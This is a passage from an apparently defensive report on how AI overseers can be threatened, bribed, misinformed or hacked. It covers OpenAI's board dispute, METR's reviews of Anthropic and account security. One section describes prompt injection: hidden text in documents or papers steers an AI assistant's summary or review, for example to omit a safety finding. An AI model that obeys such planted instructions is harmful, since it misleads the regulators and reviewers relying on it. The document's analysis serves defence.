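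These are attacks on AI companies, and the best-known targets were executives. But a threat against all of a company's employees includes the safety researchers, whose work the person making the threat may object to least. The attackers don't seem to have wanted any particular decision from their victims, but fear can still affect decisions. Ellis and colleagues found that executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products in public. A safety researcher with the same worry might decline to sign a report or testify at a hearing.

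The best available evidence on threats against AI regulators and evaluators comes from people in comparable jobs. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American research institute, reported in 2024 that more than 40% of state legislators had faced threats or attacks within the previous three years. Legislators also vote on abortion and guns, which anger far more people than model evaluations do. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. Scientists who had suffered abuse were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. The surveys show that public experts and officials often face threats when a subject becomes bitterly political, but they don't measure how often AI overseers are threatened.

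Evaluators have begun to attract hostile publicity. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR as "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and criticised its chief executive for supporting open borders. The article appeared in September, amid calls to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It makes its criticism openly and contains no threat, and its questions about METR's ties to Anthropic and RAND are fair to ask of any evaluator. But the chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR tests models well. Evaluators who expect such scrutiny may hesitate to publish unpopular findings.

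AI could make it easier to threaten or attack individuals. Someone who wanted to frighten an evaluator could find the evaluator's home, children's school and regular running route with a profiling tool like the one Heiding's team built. Ordinary websites already sell much of this information. After a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025, an FBI affidavit said that the suspect's notebooks listed 11 websites for looking people up. Using such sites doesn't require AI, but AI would save an attacker the work of combining the results.

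Blackmailers could also plausibly use fake sexual images against overseers, though no such case is publicly known so far. AI can make these images cheaply from photographs on a conference page, so a blackmailer no longer needs a real secret. The victim may give in despite knowing that the image is false, because she can't be sure her colleagues will believe her. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, reported finding fake sexual images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women, on pornographic websites.

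### Jobs, shares and research funding

A possible reward, such as a job, can influence an overseer even if the company hasn't offered it and doesn't know she wants it. Suppose an official earning $150,000 a year thinks she has a 20% chance of getting a job at an AI company that pays $450,000. If she believes a harsh decision would cut that chance to 10%, the decision costs her an expected $30,000 (10% of the $300,000 difference in salary) for each year she would have held the job.

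The same calculation can also give her a reason to be tough. If companies prefer to hire officials who have shown they understand the rules and can enforce them, a harsh but competent decision might raise her chance of being hired to 30%, and she would gain the same amount she otherwise stood to lose.

Research on other regulators has linked later industry jobs to both tougher and more lenient decisions. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, had generally pursued cases more aggressively if they later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. This may be because lawyers can show their skill publicly in a lawsuit, while few people notice one lenient patent decision. If so, an AI regulator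 is more likely to go easy on a company when deciding whether to ask another question about its risk report than when imposing a fine that makes the news.

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest for safety staff inside companies. A researcher whose stake is worth $2 million loses $40,000 if a delayed release lowers the company's value by 2%. The stake also gives the researcher a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but such a disaster, unlike the delay, is uncertain.

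Universities and evaluators depend on companies for money, computing power or access to models. In medicine, a 2017 review by the organisation Cochrane combined the results of many studies and found that manufacturers' own studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Nobody has measured the effect of funding as thoroughly in AI. An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on a company for access to unreleased models, because without it the evaluator has much less to evaluate.

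The study that deals most directly with AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Fifteen said that companies influence which issues policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten raised the industry's influence over academic research. Seven described officials deferring to company figures because of their prestige, which would not appear on a disclosure form.

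These numbers count the experts who mentioned each kind of influence. They don't measure how strong the influence is or whether it changed any rule, and they predate the super PACs' spending on the 2026 elections. The study is good evidence of what well-informed people worried about in 2024. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none.

People do move often enough between companies, evaluators and governments for the worry to be reasonable:

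| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | Researcher at OpenAI | Founder of METR |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, 2025 |
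| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister who set up the UK institute | Paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, 2025 |

Sunak said he would give his fees to charity. Nothing public suggests that any of these people made a decision to favor a past or future employer, and five prominent examples can't show how common such moves are.

Governments and evaluators recruit from AI companies because few people learned to test the most capable models anywhere else. An agency that refused to hire them would have to rely on the companies to explain the results, which would also give the industry influence. Wei and his colleagues themselves recommend building more technical expertise in government. The case for allowing such moves is strongest when people leave a company to become overseers, because they bring knowledge the public lacks. It is weaker when officials join a company, because the company gains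 their knowledge of how the regulator works and whom it listens to. But an agency that barred its staff from ever joining the industry would struggle to hire good engineers, so conflict-of-interest rules usually restrict which cases people may handle and how soon they may lobby former colleagues.

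## Steering boards and evaluators through the information they receive

A company can mislead its overseers without threatening or paying anyone, because boards and outside evaluators rely mostly on the documents, briefings and access it gives them. Most directors have other jobs and see little of the company between meetings. Evaluators know better what to ask for, but they usually can't search the company's files for results they haven't been told about. Either group may reason carefully from what it is given and still reach the wrong conclusion.

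| Method | How it can mislead | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The overseer never learns of a failed test or a skipped review | Nobody thought it important |
| Late delivery | The papers arrive too close to the vote for anyone to read them properly | The analysis took longer than planned |
| Selective access | The evaluator can test one model but not the stronger one that staff use | Security, or too little computing power to spare |
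| Favourable choice of tests | The company reports only the runs that went well | The other runs had technical faults |
| Redaction | Readers get a conclusion without the evidence for it | The evidence would help rivals or criminals |

The innocent explanations are often true, and one late document is almost no evidence of intent. Under the deception test, a company that leaves something out is manipulating its overseers only if it intends to create a false impression. Redaction is not in itself manipulation, and readers can at least see from a marked redaction that something is missing, whereas they may not notice an omission.

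A company can mislead an evaluator by choosing which test results to show, even when every result is genuine. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that each run of a test has a 30% chance of missing. If the company does five independent runs, the chance that at least one misses the ability is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The company could then show the evaluator only a properly conducted run in which the model looked harmless. The evaluator could expose this by asking how many runs there were, provided the company answered truthfully.

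### OpenAI's board and the complaint about candour

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Six months later, Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, said in a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

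Toner also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and she repeated this in court in 2026. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed". This well-known example is weaker evidence of manipulation than it sounds, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using a type of model that had been available to developers for months, and few people there expected it to become famous.

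The journalist Keach Hagey reported a more serious example in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, an employee stopped a director in a hallway and revealed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, which nobody had told the board. If Hagey's account is right, the directors learned about both matters only because one of them asked for documents and an employee spoke up.

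Altman denies misleading the directors. In 2024 he said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that there had been "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal, and said "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also said he was unaware of some of the accusations.

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

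- **The cause** was a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the board. Worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not lead to the dismissal.
- **The directors** acted within their broad discretion, but moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- **Altman's conduct** did not require his removal.

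Both sides can find support in the investigation's findings. The loss of trust it found is roughly what the directors had described, and its finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal leaves open whether he was candid. The two directors who oversaw the investigation had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full findings. Outsiders judging how well OpenAI informed its board therefore depend largely on what the company chose to publish.

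Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since added detail. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist and another of the four directors, spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for his fellow directors (RTÉ). In a memo to the board, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, 2026). Tasha McCauley, the third director to testify against Altman, said the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

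Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony count partly as one source. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her claims with some of the other people involved. The directors depended on an insider for their case against Altman, much as they had depended on Altman for news of the company. Toner's discovery about the safety approvals is better evidence because she checked what Altman had told the board against a document.

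Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature isn't evidence that he had stopped believing the memo. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, benefited from testimony that damaged Altman, but Toner had made similar complaints publicly two years before the trial.

Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

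The directors also lost control of what others heard. McCauley testified that they had received reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", though this account is second-hand. The directors had told the staff very little, partly to protect Murati as a source, according to Hagey. Within days nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and most had never seen the evidence against him.

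### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluators can negotiate for access, which few directors do, but the company still sets many of the terms. Those terms varied considerably across METR's several reviews of Anthropic in 2026. METR's September assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

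| Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, a few tests of its own over ten working days | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
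| Speed of AI research, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and did |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance.

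Access on these terms works only if the company is honest. After an earlier pilot review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did so. METR has also disclosed compromises it made for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. It also let companies leave the study silently, and if one did, readers might take the remaining companies for the whole group.

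METR has still criticised Anthropic's work, concluding in May that the section of the company's February risk report on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). The section relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was little help in judging the overall risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a non-public document with more of the evidence, and METR also drew on five passages that the company had removed from the public report.

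An evaluator who can read both the public and private versions of a report can tell the public whether the missing parts matter. Anthropic said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version, and said this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

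The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, so it isn't evidence of a lie. But a reader would have assumed the estimate was well below two, and only someone with the private version could have known how close to two it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

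In METR's October review, examples that appeared only in the internal report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What redaction keeps readers from checking

In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since many people who worry about AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, think the industry is already moving too fast. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

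METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its work, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, which makes it much harder for a company to use redaction to deceive them. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

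Readers can still check the public part of the argument, but it leaves a lot open. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, and its estimate depends on how one does the analysis:

| Analysis of the index | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
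|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A careful reader with only these figures could argue for a slight acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its central estimate also rested on evidence that outsiders can't see, so anyone who accepts "about twice" is partly trusting METR's judgement. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to do this "much more than would be ideal".

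Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, objects to this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that outsiders shouldn't also have to trust them on hard scientific questions. If evaluators published their evidence, scientists could tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra concedes that evaluators have to accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would also have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

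A British parliamentary committee has already asked for the unredacted METR report on Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a response titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but does not prevent the company from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

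Byrne's proposal would let a second group check METR's reading of the evidence without showing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors. It would also create another copy of the evidence for spies to target, and members of Parliament would need expert help to judge it, perhaps from METR or a former Anthropic employee.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced one response to this problem: the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, though Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who can search internal systems is much harder to mislead by omission, because the company no longer chooses every document the evaluator sees. But the company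 may find it easier to watch what evaluators look for when they use its laptops, and it can still withdraw their access.

### Hidden instructions to an overseer's AI assistant

Overseers may also receive more text than they can read. The misalignment section alone of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long. A regulator with a small staff has good reason to have an AI assistant summarise such a document, and someone could then tamper with the summary too.

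One way to steer overseers is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a document or message so that an AI assistant reading it follows the text's instructions. This works because the assistant receives both its user's request and the document as text, and can't always tell which parts are instructions. The attacker can hide the injected text from human readers, for example by making it the same colour as the page. An overseer who asks the assistant for a summary then sees an ordinary document and a fluent summary, and has no obvious reason to suspect either.

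Some researchers have tried to influence reviews of their papers by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in the text. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that it had found 17 such papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before journals have reviewed it. A search described in Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18. Some of the instructions only asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for judging the paper.

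Defenders of the practice said the text was a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the papers' authors. A trap would work just as well if it made the AI insert an odd but harmless phrase, so it would not need to request praise. Lin accepts that motives probably varied and that some authors may have copied the text naively.

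Eighteen papers is a tiny number, but it is a minimum, because the search looked only for particular phrases on one website. Authors could have put hidden instructions in the version they sent to reviewers and removed them before posting the paper publicly. The count is also not evidence that the instructions got any of the 18 papers a better review.

In 2025, the computer scientist Janis Keuper tested the effect of hidden instructions on about a thousand AI-written reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Very simple instructions raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance to up to 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without the instructions, which left little room for an increase. The results are therefore a reason to worry about AI reviewers' leniency at least as much as about hidden text.

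*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested several kinds of hidden instruction on commercial AI models, using 26 papers in its main experiments. Some were not very effective. Both studies also used models well behind those of late 2026, and the newer models may resist such instructions better or worse. The results give overseers reason to be suspicious of an AI-written verdict on an untrusted document, but they don't show how often a current assistant would be fooled.

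These cases and experiments involved academic reviewers, not AI regulators or auditors, so they show only that such an attack on overseers is plausible. An AI company would take a considerable risk by hiding instructions in its own risk report, because its name is on the document and anyone who copied the text into a plain file might find them. An outsider would risk less, because the EU's AI Office invites complaints from the public and someone could submit one under a false name. Hidden text in the complaint could make an AI assistant rank it as urgent or play down complaints about a particular company.

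The most useful instruction for an attacker who wants to influence a decision would probably be to leave something out. An official might notice if a summary praised a company too warmly, but she is much less likely to notice that it omitted a safety test on page 61 of the original document, unless she or a colleague has read that page.

A summary can also be slanted without any hidden text. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. An overseer who used Claude to summarise the report would depend on Anthropic for the evidence, one of the reviews of that evidence, and the tool that selected what she read. No public evidence suggests that Claude favours Anthropic in such summaries, but comparing its summary with one from another company's model would be an easy check.

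## Protecting accounts, devices and conversations

Most attacks on an overseer's accounts or conversations require several steps, and a defence only has to stop one of them. Overseers have little time for security, so they need to know which step each measure stops and how an attacker could get round it.

| The attacker's step | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Win the target's trust by email | Contact the supposed sender another way | A fraud that asks for nothing unusual |
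| Relay a sign-in through a fake page | Passkey or security key | A weaker sign-in method that is still switched on |
| Keep using a stolen session | Sign out everywhere, remove unknown sign-in methods | Anything the attacker has already copied |
| Take over a phone or computer | Updates, Apple's Lockdown Mode | Flaws that the maker hasn't fixed |
| Imitate a voice or face | Call back on a known number, ask for an agreed phrase | A caller who controls the real person's phone |
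| Record a meeting | Search the room, leave devices outside | A participant who repeats what they heard |

### How a passkey defeats a fake sign-in page

TA419's relayed sign-in page could capture passwords and one-time codes because people can type both into any website. A *passkey* gives them nothing to type. It is a secret stored on a phone or computer, while a *security key* is a small separate device, often plugged into a USB port, that does the same job. Both work like this:

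1. When the user registers, the device creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, gives the website the public one and records the website's address.
2. At each sign-in, the website sends a random number called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address and uses it to sign the challenge and the address together. The website checks the signature with the public key.

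On a relayed page, the address in the browser is the attacker's, so the device finds no matching key, whether or not the user notices anything wrong. *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA* explains that even if the device signed the challenge, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real website would reject it. (FIDO is the family of technical standards behind passkeys and security keys.)

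Physical security keys stopped an attack on Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, on 20 July 2022. In less than a minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare (2022) reported that three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried to use them but could not sign in without the physical key that every employee needed.

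A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against another company, Twilio. This suggests that the sign-in methods made the difference, though the two companies may have differed in other ways. Cloudflare's report on the attack also promotes several of its own products, but the company buys its security keys from other firms and had no obvious reason to falsely report that three employees fell for a fake login page.

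Attackers still use sign-in relay pages on a large scale. In April 2026, Microsoft observed a campaign that targeted more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations in three days with emails about a supposed code-of-conduct investigation. The final page relayed the sign-in, as TA419's did.

### What a passkey leaves open

A passkey protects an account only if an attacker can't get in another way. Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* (2025) describes a test in which researchers made a fake page show an error and ask the user to pick a different sign-in method. If the user picked a one-time code, the phishing attack that the passkey would have blocked worked again. The technique works only if the account still allows a weaker method, which Proofpoint says is usually the case because administrators want a way to recover accounts. The company had not yet seen criminals use it. The weakness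 depends largely on account settings, so an overseer can ask whoever manages the account whether anyone could sign in without the passkey.

Account recovery raises the same problem. If a help desk will reset an account for anyone who convincingly claims to have lost a key, an attacker can call and make that claim. An owner who keeps a second key somewhere safe can still sign in after losing the first, so the account doesn't need an easy recovery route.

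Criminals have also begun to target the passkey setup process. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that has used phone calls and fake websites to do this since April 2026 at companies that use Microsoft 365. The group mainly wants to extort money, and the listed targets are businesses, not overseers. Someone who has just heard that passkeys are safe may well trust a caller who offers to help set one up. The safest rule is to add a passkey only from the account's own settings page, and never during a call that someone else started.

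An intruder may also add their own passkey to an account. OffSeq's *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (2026) describes criminal software that does this silently, so that the intruder can return even after the victim changes the password and closes every session. The page is a machine-written summary of a news report, so the details are uncertain, but checking the account's registered passkeys after a break-in takes only a minute.

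Three other gaps have nothing to do with how the user signs in:

- **Session cookies.** The website issues the cookie after the passkey has done its work, so malicious software on the computer can still copy it. Signing out of all sessions usually makes the copy useless.
- **App passwords.** A passkey would not have stopped Keir Giles from sending his to the attackers. Google's Advanced Protection Program, a stricter setting for personal accounts, doesn't allow app passwords.
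- **Infected devices.** Someone who controls a computer can read whatever its owner opens. The fake Cloudflare page was designed to download remote-control software after the sign-in, though no employee got that far.

### Does anti-phishing training work?

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre assigned them at random to five groups. Four got different kinds of lesson after a click, while the control group saw only an error page. Each person received one fake email a month for eight months.

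On average across the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. If clicks are independent, training would reduce the chance that at least one person clicks in an office of 30 with these click rates from about 99% to 98%.

Whether people clicked depended far more on the email than on the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. The centre's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference either, since people who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

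Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who were given one but didn't finish it. That may be because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. But people who finished the non-interactive lessons did no better than those who didn't, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

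Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which sells security training, replied that such studies are too limited and don't run training as his company recommends, with tests at least monthly. He admits in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* that he is biased. He says the share of people who click falls from more than 30% at new customers to under 5%. KnowBe4 (2026) reports a 79% drop after a year of training, based on 14.8 million users.

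A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without training, even with a sample that large. When 2% of people fall for one email and 31% fall for another, a customer could get most of the improvement by happening to send easier emails later. The complaint about frequency is also weak, because the San Diego staff got roughly one test a month. Their annual course also used KnowBe4's material.

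Making the lessons compulsory might stop people from closing them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European group of companies who had to complete a lesson after each mistake. Unsafe responses fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year, but this study had no untrained group either. The paper also reports that people who got feedback were 70% less likely to repeat a mistake, a figure apparently based on the fact that about 70% of those who failed once didn't fail again. Since 64.5% of all staff never failed, many of those who failed only once would probably have avoided a second mistake without any lesson.

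Grimes is more convincing when he argues that technical defences can't stop every deception. A security key wouldn't stop an analyst from answering TA419's first email with a candid opinion. Ho's team also measured only clicks, not whether training led people to report suspicious emails sooner. Cloudflare staff began reporting the texts within about a minute, and the fake site was offline 36 minutes later. The company encourages reports even though more than 90% of those its security team receives are false alarms, and it didn't reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords.

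*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 17 test campaigns at an American university, staff who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. Lessons that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the rest. An overseer's office would therefore do better to give security keys first to the people who keep clicking, and to spend its training time on how to report.

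### Checking a caller without judging the voice

In experiments, people recognised cloned voices too unreliably for careful listening to be much protection. Other checks work even if the imitation is perfect.

The simplest way to verify a caller is to hang up and call back on a number the overseer already had. An attacker who has cloned someone's voice usually can't answer that person's phone. The number must not come from the caller or from a recent email, since the attacker may have written the email. The overseer should then ask about the request itself. Asking the real Lynne Parker "Did you invite me to join a committee?" would have exposed her impersonator immediately.

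An overseer has no known number for a stranger, so they have to find the switchboard of the stranger's claimed organisation independently. If Giles had called the State Department, its staff could have checked whether a Claudie Weber worked there. *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024), a leaflet from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also suggests calling to verify unknown accounts before accepting their message requests.

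An agreed phrase helps confirm who is calling when calling back is impossible, for example when a colleague is travelling and has borrowed a phone. The two people should choose it in person and keep it out of their email. They should replace it after each use, because anyone listening will have heard it. A question about a shared memory is a weaker substitute, since an attacker who has read years of stolen email may know the answer.

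Junior staff may not dare to ask a senior regulator for a phrase. The regulator can solve this by giving it without being asked.

An office can require confirmation through a second channel for unusual requests, whoever seems to be making them. It helps to decide in advance which requests count as unusual, such as those to send a confidential file to a new address, change a threshold in a draft rule or create a password for somebody else. The two channels have to be separate. If email and Teams chat run under the same Microsoft account, someone who has stolen the session can use both.

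Regulators can't insist on these checks with an anonymous whistleblower, but they can still listen, because hearing a report is fairly safe. The risk rises when an official opens an attachment or reveals something confidential in reply. The office should therefore open attachments on a computer with no access to its other systems and reveal nothing confidential until it has tested the story.

### Meeting rooms and phones

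Professional sweeps of meeting rooms often look for radio signals, but a recorder that only stores sound may not transmit any, so someone also has to search the room by hand. These checks are reliable only until someone next enters the room unsupervised, so they are best done just before a sensitive meeting, and the room should stay locked until the meeting starts.

An organisation can make searches of rooms and calendars, like those Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly made at OpenAI, less useful by hiding the subject and participants of sensitive meetings from other staff and choosing the room at the last minute. A small evaluator that can't afford regular sweeps can meet in a room with only a table, a few chairs and bare walls, which takes just minutes to search.

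Device rules should cover phones, smart watches, earphones and laptops, including those of directors and visitors, because spyware can switch on a microphone without the owner's knowledge. AI note-taking tools are a separate risk because they turn a conversation into a transcript that a thief can later find in somebody's mailbox. If someone joins by video from home, nobody has searched the room they are in.

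Attackers can also intercept ordinary phone calls and texts. After hackers linked to the Chinese government attacked telecoms networks, CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, advised people in senior government and political positions to assume that their mobile communications could be intercepted or altered. It urged them to use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. According to Captain Compliance's *CISA's Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*, the agency updated this guidance in November 2025. Encryption doesn't help if one of the phones is infected, and it doesn't prove who is writing. For example, the person who impersonated Marco Rubio used an encrypted app.

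### Who qualifies for extra help?

Governments and technology companies offer free protection to people at high risk, but they designed few of these schemes with AI oversight in mind. CISA's *High-Risk Communities* names activists, journalists, academics and employees of civil society organisations. CISA's *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources* adds think tanks. Neither mentions regulators, presumably because governments are supposed to protect their own staff.

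In its advice for high-risk users, Britain's NCSC names people in politics, academia, journalism and law, including political staffers. Its general definition, as quoted in GrowthInvest's *UK NCSC publishes advice for high risk users*, is broader and covers anyone whose work gives them access to, or influence over, sensitive information that could interest a foreign state. That describes an AI regulator well. *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals*, from New Zealand's NCSC, comes closest to naming overseers, since it lists senior public servants who influence policy, advisers in fields of geostrategic interest and people who help govern major listed companies.

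| Person | CISA (United States) | NCSC (Britain) | Google, Apple and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Mobile guidance for senior officials; not a named high-risk community | Fits the general definition, but not a named group | Google's and Apple's settings for personal use |
| Legislator's aide | Mobile guidance, if senior | Named | The same |
| Think-tank analyst | Named | Fits the general definition; academics are named | The same, plus Microsoft AccountGuard if an eligible employer joins |
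| Employee of a small evaluator | Probably, if it is a non-profit; unclear if it is a company | Fits the general definition, if the work is sensitive | The same as for the analyst |

The help available to people who qualify differs by country. In the US, CISA's *Cybersecurity Resources for High-Risk Communities* mainly lists other organisations' services. These include free security keys from Yubico, which people in certain fields can apply for, and an emergency helpline run by Access Now, a digital rights group. It also lists Optery, which removes personal information from the internet and so makes it harder to find an overseer's home. CISA doesn't vouch for how well any of these services work.

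The Record's *GCHQ to protect UK election candidates' phones from cyberattacks* reports that in 2024 the NCSC launched Personal Internet Protection for high-risk people, including parliamentary candidates. According to SC Media UK, the service warns users who try to visit a website that the NCSC knows to be malicious, and blocks outgoing traffic to it. A list of known malicious sites would probably not have included the fake Cloudflare page, which was less than an hour old when the texts arrived. The NCSC also has a service that alerts people to malicious activity on their personal accounts.

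The American agency CISA gives better advice on signing in than the NCSC does. According to TechTarget's summary, CISA recommends using FIDO methods and moving away from codes sent by text message. The NCSC's 2024 leaflet recommends authenticator apps, which would not have stopped TA419.

The large providers are less selective. Anyone with a personal Google account can turn on Advanced Protection for free, and recent Apple devices offer Lockdown Mode, which disables features that spyware could exploit. Microsoft's AccountGuard, which includes warnings about attacks by foreign states, is for organisations that already pay for Microsoft 365. A think-tank analyst can't join alone, and a commercial auditor may not qualify at all, but either can buy a security key without anyone's permission.

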